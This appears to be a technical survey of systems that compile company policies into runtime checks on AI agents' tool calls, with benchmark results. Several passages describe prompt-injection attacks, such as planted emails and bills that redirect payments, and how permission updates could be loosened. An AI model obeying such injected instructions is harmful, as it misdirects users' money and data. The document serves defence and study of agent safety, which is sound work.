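# Compiling natural-language policies into runtime guardrail rules for tool-using agents

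## What compiling a written policy into tool-call checks means

Policy compilation for AI agents means translating an organisation's written rules into conditions that a program can test before an agent acts. A language model usually does this translation once, ahead of time. The program then checks the agent's actions against these conditions before they reach systems such as a booking database, a bank account or a patient's record. Researchers and vendors have worked on the idea since 2024 because agents that are only given the rules to read often break them.

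A tool-using agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of functions, known as tools, with the arguments each one takes. It replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `cancel_reservation(reservation_id)`. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model takes another turn. Because the model only writes requests, other software can inspect each one before the function runs.

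*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how businesses traditionally relied on trained staff to apply rules about refunds or cancellations, or had experts hard-code the rules into products such as Google Dialogflow. With a language model, it is easier to paste the policy document into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Nobody has to rewrite the document, and edits to it take effect immediately.

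An instruction in a prompt changes how likely the model is to produce a given call, but it doesn't rule any call out. In *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service test, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) removed the policy from the prompt of gpt-4o, the strongest model in their comparison. Its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the policy had been helping. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, and they suspect that the agent had never relied much on the retail policy. Even with the policy in place, a quarter of the failed retail runs that they traced to the agent came from misunderstanding or ignoring a rule.

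*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counted violations by an agent that had the airline policy in its prompt and no other safeguard. Of the agent's 353 state-changing calls, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one of the clauses checked. The rate drops to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced actions. The agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, far from the frontier. A stronger model would presumably do better, but nothing would stop a bad request from reaching the database, and the model would still read text from outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent opens, so the policy and the attack reach the model as text in the same context.

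### The airline cancellation rule, compiled by hand

A clause is one requirement in the written policy, usually a sentence or part of one. The τ-bench airline policy has these on cancellation, slightly condensed:

- A customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight.
- Otherwise, basic economy and economy reservations qualify only with travel insurance, and only if the insured condition applies. Business class always qualifies.
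- If the customer has already used any segment of the trip, the agent cannot cancel and must transfer the customer to a human.
- Before any action that updates the booking database, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes".

The airline's software does not check whether a reservation qualifies. `cancel_reservation` will cancel an ineligible booking if the agent asks it to. A hand-made check might look like this:

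```
check before cancel_reservation(reservation_id):

  r = reservation record for reservation_id

  # prohibition
  if the customer has flown any segment of r:
      REFUSE "Trip partly used: transfer to a human."

  # prohibition
  eligible = (now - r.booking_time <= 24 hours)
          or (the airline cancelled a flight in r)
          or (r.cabin == business)
          or (r.insured and reason in {health, weather})
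  if not eligible:
      REFUSE "No ground for cancellation applies."

  # precondition
  if the customer has not said yes to cancelling r:
      REFUSE "List the details and ask for a yes."

  ALLOW
```

The gate is the component that runs such a check. It sits outside the agent, receives each proposed tool call, and allows or refuses it. Each condition in the code is a predicate, which is true or false depending on the proposed call and the known facts. A prohibition blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its predicate is true. A binding pairs one rule with one tool that it guards. The confirmation rule needs a binding to every tool that changes a booking, but it should not be bound to the flight-search tool, or the agent would have to ask permission to look up a flight.

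Two invented customers write in at 15:00 on 15 May 2024, the benchmark's fixed "now". The first booked an uninsured economy ticket at 18:00 the previous evening. The agent lists the details, the customer says yes, and the agent proposes the cancellation call. The customer has flown no segment, booked 21 hours ago, and has confirmed, so the gate allows the call. The second customer booked an uninsured basic economy ticket on 10 May, has had a change of plan, and also says yes. The flown-segment test passes, but none of the four grounds for eligibility holds, so the gate refuses the call before it reaches the confirmation test. It returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which can then explain the rule or try something the policy permits. Without the gate, the database would have recorded the cancellation.

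The check needs more facts than the call carries.

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Which reservation | The call's argument |
| Booking time, cabin, insurance | The reservation record in the database |
| Segments flown, flights cancelled by the airline | Flight records in the database |
| Current time | A clock (in the benchmark, a line of the policy) |
| Reason for cancelling | The conversation |
| Explicit "yes" | The conversation |

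The two facts from the conversation are the hardest to check. The program has only the customer's word for the reason, and it has to decide whether "sure, go ahead" counts as a yes, and to what. Yu and colleagues accept facts from tool results and from the user's own turns, never from the agent's claims. An injected document can get an agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, but their scheme ignores that claim. Each confirmation also covers only one attempted change, so an agent that retries a failed booking has to ask again.

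Writing this short check meant settling questions that the cancellation section leaves open. The words "health or weather" come from the booking section, where the policy describes the insurance. The confirmation rule lists database updates in brackets, but cancelling is not among them. Zwerdling and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both apply the rule to cancellations anyway. This is surely what the airline would want, but it is an interpretation. The policy does not include "cancelled" among the flight statuses it describes, so whoever writes the check has to find out how the database records a cancelled flight. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) reworded the section to put the bar on partly flown trips first, followed by a list of the four grounds, any one of which suffices. This version is much easier to compile, but most companies' policies have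 had no such edit.

### What the model writes, who checks it, and what runs later

In compilation proper, a language model does this job offline, usually with other checks, turning clauses into rules that a machine can apply. Existing systems differ first in what the model writes. In ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, it writes program code much like the pseudocode above. Code can express almost any clause, but it can also contain almost any bug. NOMOS limits the model to short logic rules built from a fixed stock of predicates, 34 of them across three customer-service domains. Simple comparisons with the list of tools then catch many mistakes, but a clause with no matching predicate gets no rule. In other systems, the model writes a permission policy in a language such as Cedar, stating which calls may run under which conditions. In PolicyGuard, it writes a plain-language checklist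 for each tool.

A person or a program then has to check the output. A person can read it. Software can run it against compliant and non-compliant example requests, look for rules that could never work as written, or use a theorem prover to check whether the code meets a formal specification. These checks are not interchangeable. A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification means what the prose meant, and translation from prose is the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the right meaning. This shows that a translation can be well-formed and still wrong. The figures don't estimate how often a compiled cancellation rule would be wrong, because a PDDL planning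 problem is a different target from a rule about one tool call, and the survey gives most of its principal claims the lowest certainty rating.

The remaining choice is whether to use a model for checks while the agent is running. A deterministic gate always gives the same answer for the same facts, and Yu and colleagues measured about three microseconds per decision. A checklist needs a second model to read the dialogue at each state-changing call. That model can interpret replies like "sure, go ahead", but it can also get arithmetic wrong. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge recorded calls, it wrongly judged four times that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour window. Some designs combine the two approaches. VeriGuard fixes its code in advance but calls a model at each check to map the agent's data onto the code's inputs.

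### False refusals and missed violations

A gate can fail in two directions. In a false refusal, or over-blocking, it refuses a call that the written policy permits. In a missed violation, or under-blocking, it allows a call that the policy forbids. The yardstick in both cases is the written policy, so a gate that applies a badly compiled rule perfectly still makes errors. Here are 100 invented calls:

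| | Gate refuses | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the call | 16 | 4 (missed violations) | 20 |
| Policy permits the call | 8 (false refusals) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Of the gate's 24 refusals, 16 were correct, a precision of about 67%. The gate refused 16 of the 20 forbidden calls, a recall of 80%. It also refused 8 of the 80 permitted calls, or 10%.

A gate's precision depends heavily on how often the agent proposes forbidden calls. If the same gate, with 80% recall and a 10% rate of refusing permitted calls, is used with a better agent that proposes only 2 forbidden calls in 100, it will make on average 1.6 correct refusals and 9.8 false ones, and its precision falls to about 14%.

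Missing facts can cause errors even when the rules are correct. Under default-deny, a call runs only if the gate can establish that the policy permits it; under default-allow, it runs unless the gate can establish that the policy forbids it. An operator has to choose one for tools that no rule mentions, and the same choice arises within each rule when a fact is missing. In NOMOS, a precondition with a missing fact blocks the call, while a prohibition with a missing fact silently lets it pass, so Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for confirmation and authorisation clauses. The eligibility test above could be written as "refuse while no ground holds" or "refuse until some ground holds". The two are equivalent when the reservation record is complete, but if the booking time is missing, the first can allow a cancellation that the second would stop. The compiled airline rules in *NOMOS* use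 the first form.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated workplaces. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works on a mock database, which in the airline case holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain any required information. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore succeed while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without asking for confirmation. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule.

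τ²-bench keeps the airline and retail domains, with revised policies and tasks, and adds a telecom domain of 114 tasks. There the customer has tools too, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

AgentDojo measures resistance to prompt injection in four settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. It pairs ordinary user tasks with goals that an attacker hides in the data the agent reads. In banking, 16 tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the scorer finds that the attacker reached the goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. AgentDojo has no written policy, so anyone testing compiled rules on it has to write one first, possibly with the attacks in mind.

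MedAgentBench tests agents on medical tasks in a simulated patient-record system. It is useful here mainly as a source of recorded runs for replay, which means applying rules to a finished run's recorded calls without rerunning the agent.

Customer-service results often come as pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

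C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The ratio is the fraction of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts. Then pass^1 is 4/5, or 0.8, pass^2 is C(4,2)/C(5,2) = 6/10, or 0.6, and pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. The decline can be steep in practice: on the τ-bench retail tasks, gpt-4o succeeded in over 60% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

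## GuardAgent, ShieldAgent, AgentSpec and Progent: the first systems, 2024 to 2025

None of these four early systems is a full policy compiler. GuardAgent, from June 2024, writes new checking code each time it judges the agent. ShieldAgent, from March 2025, extracts its rules in advance but needs a model to apply them. AgentSpec, from the same month, is a rule language, and people wrote most of its rules. Progent, from April 2025, uses a model to derive permissions from each user's request. The original experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3 models, which newer models have since replaced, so the scores don't show how well these systems would work with current models.

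### GuardAgent: new checking code for every case

GuardAgent is a second agent that guards the first. The operator gives it the safety rules in prose, with a description of the agent it has to guard. In the design that Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, describe, each check then runs as follows:

1. The system takes the user's input and the guarded agent's log, and retrieves the most similar past cases from its memory.
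2. A language model writes a plan. The plan identifies the user's role or profile, picks out the rules that bear on it, and lists what the agent wants to use or do.
3. The model turns the plan into Python, using functions from a toolbox that the operator supplies. The experiments needed only two functions. One compares the databases a user may see with the databases the agent needs, and the other compares a user's profile with a list of rules.
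4. Python runs the code, which allows or denies the action and gives a reason. If the code crashes, a model reads the error message and tries to repair it, up to three times.

Xiang and colleagues built two tests. In the first, physicians, nurses and administrators put 316 questions to an agent that answers from hospital records, and each role may see only some of the columns in ten databases. The second has 200 web tasks and six invented rules, for example that only members may shop and that unvaccinated users cannot book flights. These are the shares of correct allow-or-deny decisions with GPT-4:

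| Where the rules go | Hospital questions | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Into the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| To a second model that judges in prose | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| To GuardAgent, which writes code | 98.7% | 90.0% |

Most of the gain on the hospital questions came from moving the rules out of the agent's prompt, and writing code added only about one percentage point. Code did help identify which data was off limits. In the cases that called for a denial, GuardAgent caught the forbidden request and listed every forbidden item 97.5% of the time, against 67.9% for the prose judge. In one case, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases. The prose judge added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permitted list and granted access, whereas GuardAgent copied the permitted list into its code and compared it with the databases the question required. On the web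 tasks, GuardAgent with GPT-4 made no false refusals but missed 20 of the 100 violations.

Putting the rules in the agent's own prompt also impaired its ordinary work. With GPT-4, the hospital agent correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it was allowed to answer. Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent left 100% of permitted work intact with every model they tried, but their other results contradict this for Llama 3.3. Its precision and recall on the web tasks imply 8 false refusals among 100 permitted tasks, so by their own definition the figure can be at most 92%.

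In the hospital test, GuardAgent reads a log that already contains the agent's answer, so it runs after the database query and can only withhold the result from the user. That is good enough for a question about a lab result, but it would be too late to stop a cancellation. Each check also takes longer than asking a model directly, and Xiang and colleagues describe the time as comparable to what the guarded agent spends on its own task.

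### ShieldAgent: weighted rules for each action

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is designed to enforce the rules in long documents such as the EU AI Act and the staff handbook of GitLab, a software company. It extracts the rules beforehand because rereading the documents at every action would be wasteful.

GPT-4o starts by splitting the document into separate policies, each with its defined terms, its scope, the constraint itself and a reference to the source passage. It then translates each policy into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The predicates come in two kinds. An action predicate such as `delete_data` stands for something the agent may do, and a state predicate such as `is_private` describes the situation. GitLab's ban on handling confidential information without authorisation produces, among others,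 this rule:

```
(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user)
    IMPLIES NOT delete_data
```

GPT-4o next revises the rules by correcting formulas to match the original wording, replacing predicates that nobody could observe, and splitting compound rules. It can start with the vaguest rules, which the system finds by measuring how closely each predicate resembles the others. GPT-4o then merges near-duplicates, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Review by human experts is optional.

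ShieldAgent then groups the rules by action. For `delete_data`, it collects every rule that mentions deletion, together with rules about the same or closely related state predicates. This collection is the action's rule circuit. When the agent tries to delete something, ShieldAgent consults only that circuit and ignores other rules, such as those on purchases. Some rules in a circuit restrict no action and only connect facts, such as the rule that private data counts as "red data" in GitLab's classification. This connection helps when the system has misjudged one of the two facts.

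Each rule also has a weight, which the system learns from runs labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating all of them as absolute could cause many false refusals.

At run time, ShieldAgent identifies the proposed action and fetches its circuit. A model plans how to find out whether each state predicate is true, for instance by searching the agent's history, asking a yes-or-no question about a page, or calling a content-moderation service. Code then tests each rule against these answers. Finally, the system compares the world in which the agent acts with the world in which it does not. Each world has the probability

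P = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the operator sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deletion circuit contains only the rule above, with a weight of 2, and that ε is −0.1. The data is confidential and the user has no authorisation. Deleting the data breaks the rule, so that world has a score of exp(0) = 1. Keeping it satisfies the rule, so that world has a score of exp(2) ≈ 7.39. The probabilities are 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for keeping. The difference is −0.76, which is below ε, so ShieldAgent refuses. If the user is authorised, the rule holds in both worlds, the difference is 0, and the deletion may go ahead.

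Now suppose training has reduced the weight to 0.1. For the unauthorised user the difference is only −0.05, so ShieldAgent allows the deletion even though it has correctly determined that the deletion breaks the rule. Low weights are useful when the extracted rule is wrong, but they are poorly suited to a clause that the organisation means to apply without exception.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent. Half of these broke at least one policy after an attack, which either poisoned the agent's memory or planted content in the web pages. ShieldAgent correctly classified 90.4% of runs under the memory attack and 91.7% under the web-page attack, compared with 73.3% and 75.8% for GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt. Its average false-positive rate was 4.8%. If safe and unsafe runs were equally common under each attack, ShieldAgent missed about 13%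 of the unsafe ones. The "recall of 90.1%" in the paper's abstract is the share of broken rules that the system correctly named, not the share of unsafe runs it caught.

The attackers targeted policies that ShieldAgent's own pipeline had extracted. Human annotators checked the label on every run, but a clause lost in extraction would not have produced a test case. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the rules were applied, not whether the set of rules was complete.

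ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds and about ten GPT-4o queries to reach each verdict, less than half the time needed to ask GPT-4o about every rule in turn. When ShieldAgent advised an agent step by step, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, the best result of any method tested on GitLab.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

AgentSpec takes the model out of the ordinary decision. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates to check and an enforcement action. This one is for a household robot:

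```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
    stop
end
```

When the robot is about to pour, the rule calls `is_into_wettable_object`, which checks the target against a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the target is a laptop, the condition holds and the robot stops. A change in the surroundings or the end of a task can also trigger a rule. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can ask the user, carry out a substitute action, or have a model reconsider. The grammar is only a few lines long, so most of the work of translating a written requirement is writing the predicate functions in ordinary Python.

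Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous household tasks, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. The robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. For an agent that runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected these and let 58 run because they were harmless, including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding a program object from stored data). Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds. These are good results, but the rules came from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. Dantas and colleagues rated the study at moderate risk of bias, their tier for work with curated benchmarks, limited coverage and no independent replication.

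In the experiment closest to policy compilation, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules. The model received a description of the agent and its tools, plus three sample rules with their predicate code. For the household and code agents, it was also given a tenth of the risky cases, and Wang and colleagues tested its rules on the rest. For the self-driving car, it got no examples and worked from traffic laws.

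| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Test cases | Risky cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | 62.50% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the household result, but these labels are misleading. The 95.56% is the share of risky cases in which a rule intervened (215 of 225), which is normally called recall. They measured the 70.96% using the dataset's safe tasks, gave no counts, and explained it partly by hazards that the rules had missed. But it can't be the share of hazards caught, which was 95.56%.

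The two labels may be swapped. If the rules intervened 303 times and 215 of these interventions were correct, precision in the usual sense would be 70.96%, and the other 88 would be false refusals of safe tasks. These counts are reconstructed from the percentages and do not appear in the paper, but they fit the errors that Wang and colleagues describe. They wanted the hand-written rule above, but when they gave o1 the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, even onto houseplants.

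Other rules were too narrow. One did not cover putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Rules against deleting critical configuration files protected only the files in o1's examples. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend stating requirements more precisely, but this leaves much of the translation to whoever writes the policy.

### Progent: permissions from the user's request

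An agent booking a hotel does not need the bank-transfer tool, so it should not be able to use it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle of least privilege to every tool call. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, for example allowing Slack messages only to the recipient `alice`. Forbidding rules take precedence, and any call that no rule allows is blocked by default. An organisation can write generic policies by hand, which stay fixed for all tasks. A language model writes the rest from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. Shi and colleagues assume that the request is not malicious.

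Some tasks need permissions that nobody can foresee. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the policy has to be expanded. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack handle, the policy can be narrowed to allow messages only to that recipient. The agent then reads an email containing an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, which also looks like a reason to expand the policy.

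In Progent, a model proposes these updates and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, classifies them. An update is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocks. The solver checks this by looking for such a call. If there is none, the update takes effect at once. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, so a manipulated model can't widen the permissions unnoticed. Approval comes either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects expansions automatically.

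With gpt-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone, with no updates, reduced it to 2.5%. But in the main experiment Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, so the 1.0% is evidence that gpt-4o wrote sensible policies, but it is little evidence about the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of Progent that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the policy. The solver flags such an update for approval, and the outcome then depends on who reviews it. These requests would be rare, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

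Yu and colleagues have since rerun Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the model from their airline test as both the agent and the policy writer. They also tested their own NOMOS gate on the same tasks and attacks.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
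| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

They have an interest in the outcome, and they could test only generated policies because Progent's public code contains no hand-written ones. The difference in benign utility between the two gates is also not significant with 16 tasks. Their breakdown of Progent's failures is the most informative part. The attacker succeeded in 16 of 288 runs. Nine came from a single request, to pay the bill "like last month", and three from a request to pay the bill in a named file. The other four involved refunds to someone in the transaction history.

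None of these requests contains the recipient's account number. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, with an invented account, the policy writer's problem looks like this:

```
"Send 50 to account GB11"
  allow send_money when recipient == GB11 and amount <= 50

"Pay the bill"
  allow send_money when recipient == ???
```

The model writes the initial policy after seeing the request and the list of tools, but before seeing the bill. It can either allow any recipient, which lets a payment to the attacker's account pass the check, or withhold permission to pay, which stops the agent from paying the bill. An update after the agent has opened the bill could add the account number, but the bill is outside data that an attacker may have altered. A stronger model might handle updates better, for instance by limiting the recipient to last month's payee, but it still could not work out an account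 number from the words "pay the bill".

### What the four designs leave unsolved

Three of the four systems need a model while the agent is working. GuardAgent calls one to plan and again to write code, ShieldAgent makes about ten queries per verdict, and Progent writes a policy for every task and may revise it after a tool call. This adds delay and expense, and identical requests can be subject to different rules. In ShieldAgent and in Progent's updates, the model also reads material that an attacker may have written. AgentSpec avoids these problems once its rules exist, unless a rule calls a model to reconsider. ToolGuard and NOMOS avoid them too.

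None of the four designs requires establishing that a rule means the same thing as the prose policy it came from. GuardAgent's repair step runs only when code crashes. In a harder version of the hospital test, without the toolbox or sample code, 29 of 316 programs failed to run, and the repair step fixed 9 of them. It would not have caught a program that ran with the wrong logic. Progent's solver compares each policy with the previous one, so it can't detect that the first one was wrong.

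Two mistakes in the published examples show how easily this sort of error gets through. The web rules that Xiang and colleagues gave to GuardAgent include one headed "Unvaccinated user cannot book a flight", but the condition printed above it requires `vaccine == false`. Code that followed it literally would turn away vaccinated passengers. In the GitLab example from Chen and colleagues, the list of predicates defines `user_authorized`, but the rule uses `is_authorized_user`. Both may be only typing errors, and GuardAgent apparently handled the flight rule correctly. Still, running a compliant and a non-compliant example, as ToolGuard does, would expose the error in the flight rule, and a program that compares names would find the GitLab mismatch.

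The dependence on wording is hardest to remove when the rules come from the user's request. Later compilers take the rules from the organisation's policy instead, so the same limits apply however the user words the request. In the banking rerun, NOMOS enforced a rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. On the four tasks where Progent had failed, NOMOS refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also refused the genuine payment for the bill in the named file, because that payee's account number appears only in the bill.

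## ToolGuard and PolicyGuard: one airline policy as code and as a checklist

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests both ToolGuard's compiled code and PolicyGuard's model-read checklists on the τ-bench airline rules. It uses the same tasks and agents for both systems, so its results are direct evidence on whether fixed code can replace a model that reads the conversation.

### ToolGuard: Python that must pass its own tests

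ToolGuard's compiler, from IBM Research, needs the policy document, a description of each tool and a formal specification of the tools' arguments and results. Its first stage, the mapper, works out which clauses concern which tool. For each tool, a language model goes through these steps:

1. It lists the policy items that apply, with a name, a description and the supporting passages for each.
2. It rereads the document for items it missed.
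3. It splits compound items into the smallest units, especially where the text joins conditions with "or", and merges duplicates.
4. It sets aside any item that a program could not check before the call, with an explanation for a human reviewer.
5. It corrects the supporting passages.
6. It writes examples of requests that comply with each item and requests that violate it.

For the cancellation rule, one compliant example is a customer who has an insured basic economy ticket and meets the insurance conditions. A violating example might be a customer who booked an uninsured basic economy ticket five days ago. A person can then edit the items and examples on a screen that shows which parts of the policy the mapping does not cover.

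Next, ordinary software writes a skeleton, with Python definitions of every data type and tool and an empty function for each guard. For the airline this comes to more than 800 lines. The skeleton is typed, meaning that it states what kind of value each field holds, so a type checker can catch a guard that asks for a field no reservation has. The model then turns the examples into tests and fills in the empty functions. In simplified and invented form:

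```
# from the skeleton
class Reservation:
    cabin: str
    insured: bool
    created_at: datetime

def guard_eligibility(args, history, api):
    ...            # the model writes this part

# from a violating example
def test_old_uninsured_ticket():
    api.get_reservation_details = returns(
        Reservation(cabin="basic_economy",
                    insured=False,
                    created_at=five_days_ago))
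    expect_refusal(guard_eligibility, reservation_id="R1")
```

The test supplies a made-up database reply, so it needs no real airline system. After each attempt, the model rewrites the function to fix any errors found by the type checker and the tests. This repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out. Each policy item has its own function and tests, so the model works on only one rule at a time. At run time, the tool's main guard runs all of these functions and allows the tool call only if every one succeeds.

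The tests can't catch a misreading that they share with the code. Suppose the mapper misses the clause that business class always qualifies for cancellation. The model will then write neither the exception nor a test for it, and the loop will finish with every test passing, even though the guard blocks business-class cancellations that the policy allows. Yu and colleagues point out that the assurance covers only what the generated tests check.

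Zwerdling and colleagues therefore checked each stage against human-written material. For the mapper, one of them linked policy passages to the 14 airline tools by hand, and two others reviewed the result. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the passages it should have found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall was only 0.57. Zwerdling and colleagues consider recall more important because a reviewer can remove a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. A missing passage is also more dangerous, since no guard will enforce it.

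Irrelevant text made the mapper worse. On the original policy, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80. It fell to 0.65 when Zwerdling and colleagues appended retail rules from another benchmark, and to 0.67 when they appended invented airline rules that had no bearing on the tools. Putting the relevant policy last instead of first raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.73. The τ-bench policy is also far shorter than most company manuals, so 0.77 probably overstates the recall these 2024 models would have had in practice, though newer models may do better.

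To evaluate the guard code, Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests covering the six tools that change the database. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from the human mapping passed 82% of them on average, so the code had faults even when the mapping was correct. With GPT-4o's mapping, GPT-4.1's guards passed 75%. Changing the code-writing model made a much larger difference, as GPT-4o's guards passed only 31% with the human mapping. Failures were more common on tests where the guard should have allowed the call, and the team attributed this to invented code that stopped a guard from running to the end. In a live system that refuses calls on errors, these faults would appear as false refusals.

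They then put automatically generated guards in front of the agent's tools and ran 22 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks ten times each. Pass^1 rose from 0.450 to 0.685. Pass^10 rose from 0.227 to 0.500, which means the agent succeeded on all ten attempts in 11 tasks instead of 5. Showing the agent the policy again before every action and asking it to reconsider raised that count only to 6.

This is a large gain, but in all 22 tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The right outcome is usually a refusal, so a gate that refused every change to the database might also do well. The experiment left out the other 28 tasks, where false refusals would mainly have shown up. Another limitation, which Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a guard acts only when the agent proposes a call. If a customer is entitled to a cancellation and the agent never attempts one, the guard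 can't help.

Langflow, an open-source framework for building agents, has since made ToolGuard available as a component. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* page, a developer enters the policies as short, self-contained statements and picks a model to compile them, with Claude Sonnet recommended. "Generate" mode writes the guards into a project folder, and "Guard" mode reuses them without compiling again. With self-contained statements, the mapper has less searching to do than it would in a long document, but somebody has to write the statements.

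### PolicyGuard: a checklist and a second model

Kang and colleagues observe that much of the airline policy concerns the conversation. For example, the agent must offer insurance when a customer books a flight. PolicyGuard's compiler first has a model sort the tools into those that change the database and those that only read it. For each tool that changes the database, the model then writes a checklist of data requirements and procedural requirements. Data requirements name a read-only tool that the agent must already have used, such as a flight search before a booking. Procedural requirements describe something that must have happened in the dialogue, such as the customer accepting or declining insurance. In a second pass, a model compares each checklist with the policy and corrects it.

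At run time, each state-changing call goes to a verifier, which is a language model with its own prompt. The prompt contains the proposed call, the conversation and earlier tool results, the tool's checklist and the full policy. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it writes the agent one to three sentences about what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet answered the insurance offer. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier may pass a call with an unmet item if the policy does not require that item.

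This latitude was useful because the checklist had errors. Kang and colleagues compared it by hand with the 43 requirements they found in the airline policy. It stated 34 of them exactly and 8 partially, and left out one, the rule that the cabin can't change once the customer has flown any segment. It also gave a free-baggage allowance of three instead of four, and turned some descriptive sentences into duties, such as telling the customer how long a refund takes. When the researchers removed the policy text and made the verifier refuse any change with an unmet item, it blocked 60% of proposed changes instead of 44%, and success on tasks that call for a change fell from 44% to 29%.

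Removing the dialogue hurt performance more. With the policy but no checklist, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs on tasks that call for a change. Without the user's and agent's messages, the verifier allowed no changes in any of the 104 runs.

### The two systems on the same tasks

For the comparison, Kang and colleagues used all 50 tasks in the revised airline domain of τ²-bench. In 24 the agent should refuse the request, and in 26 it should make a change. They gave ToolGuard a mapping that people had curated and had GPT 5.4 write its code. GPT 5.4 also wrote PolicyGuard's checklist. The verifier was always the same model as the agent. These are the numbers of tasks in which all four attempts succeeded:

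| Agent | Safeguard | Refusal tasks (24) | Change tasks (26) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 30 |

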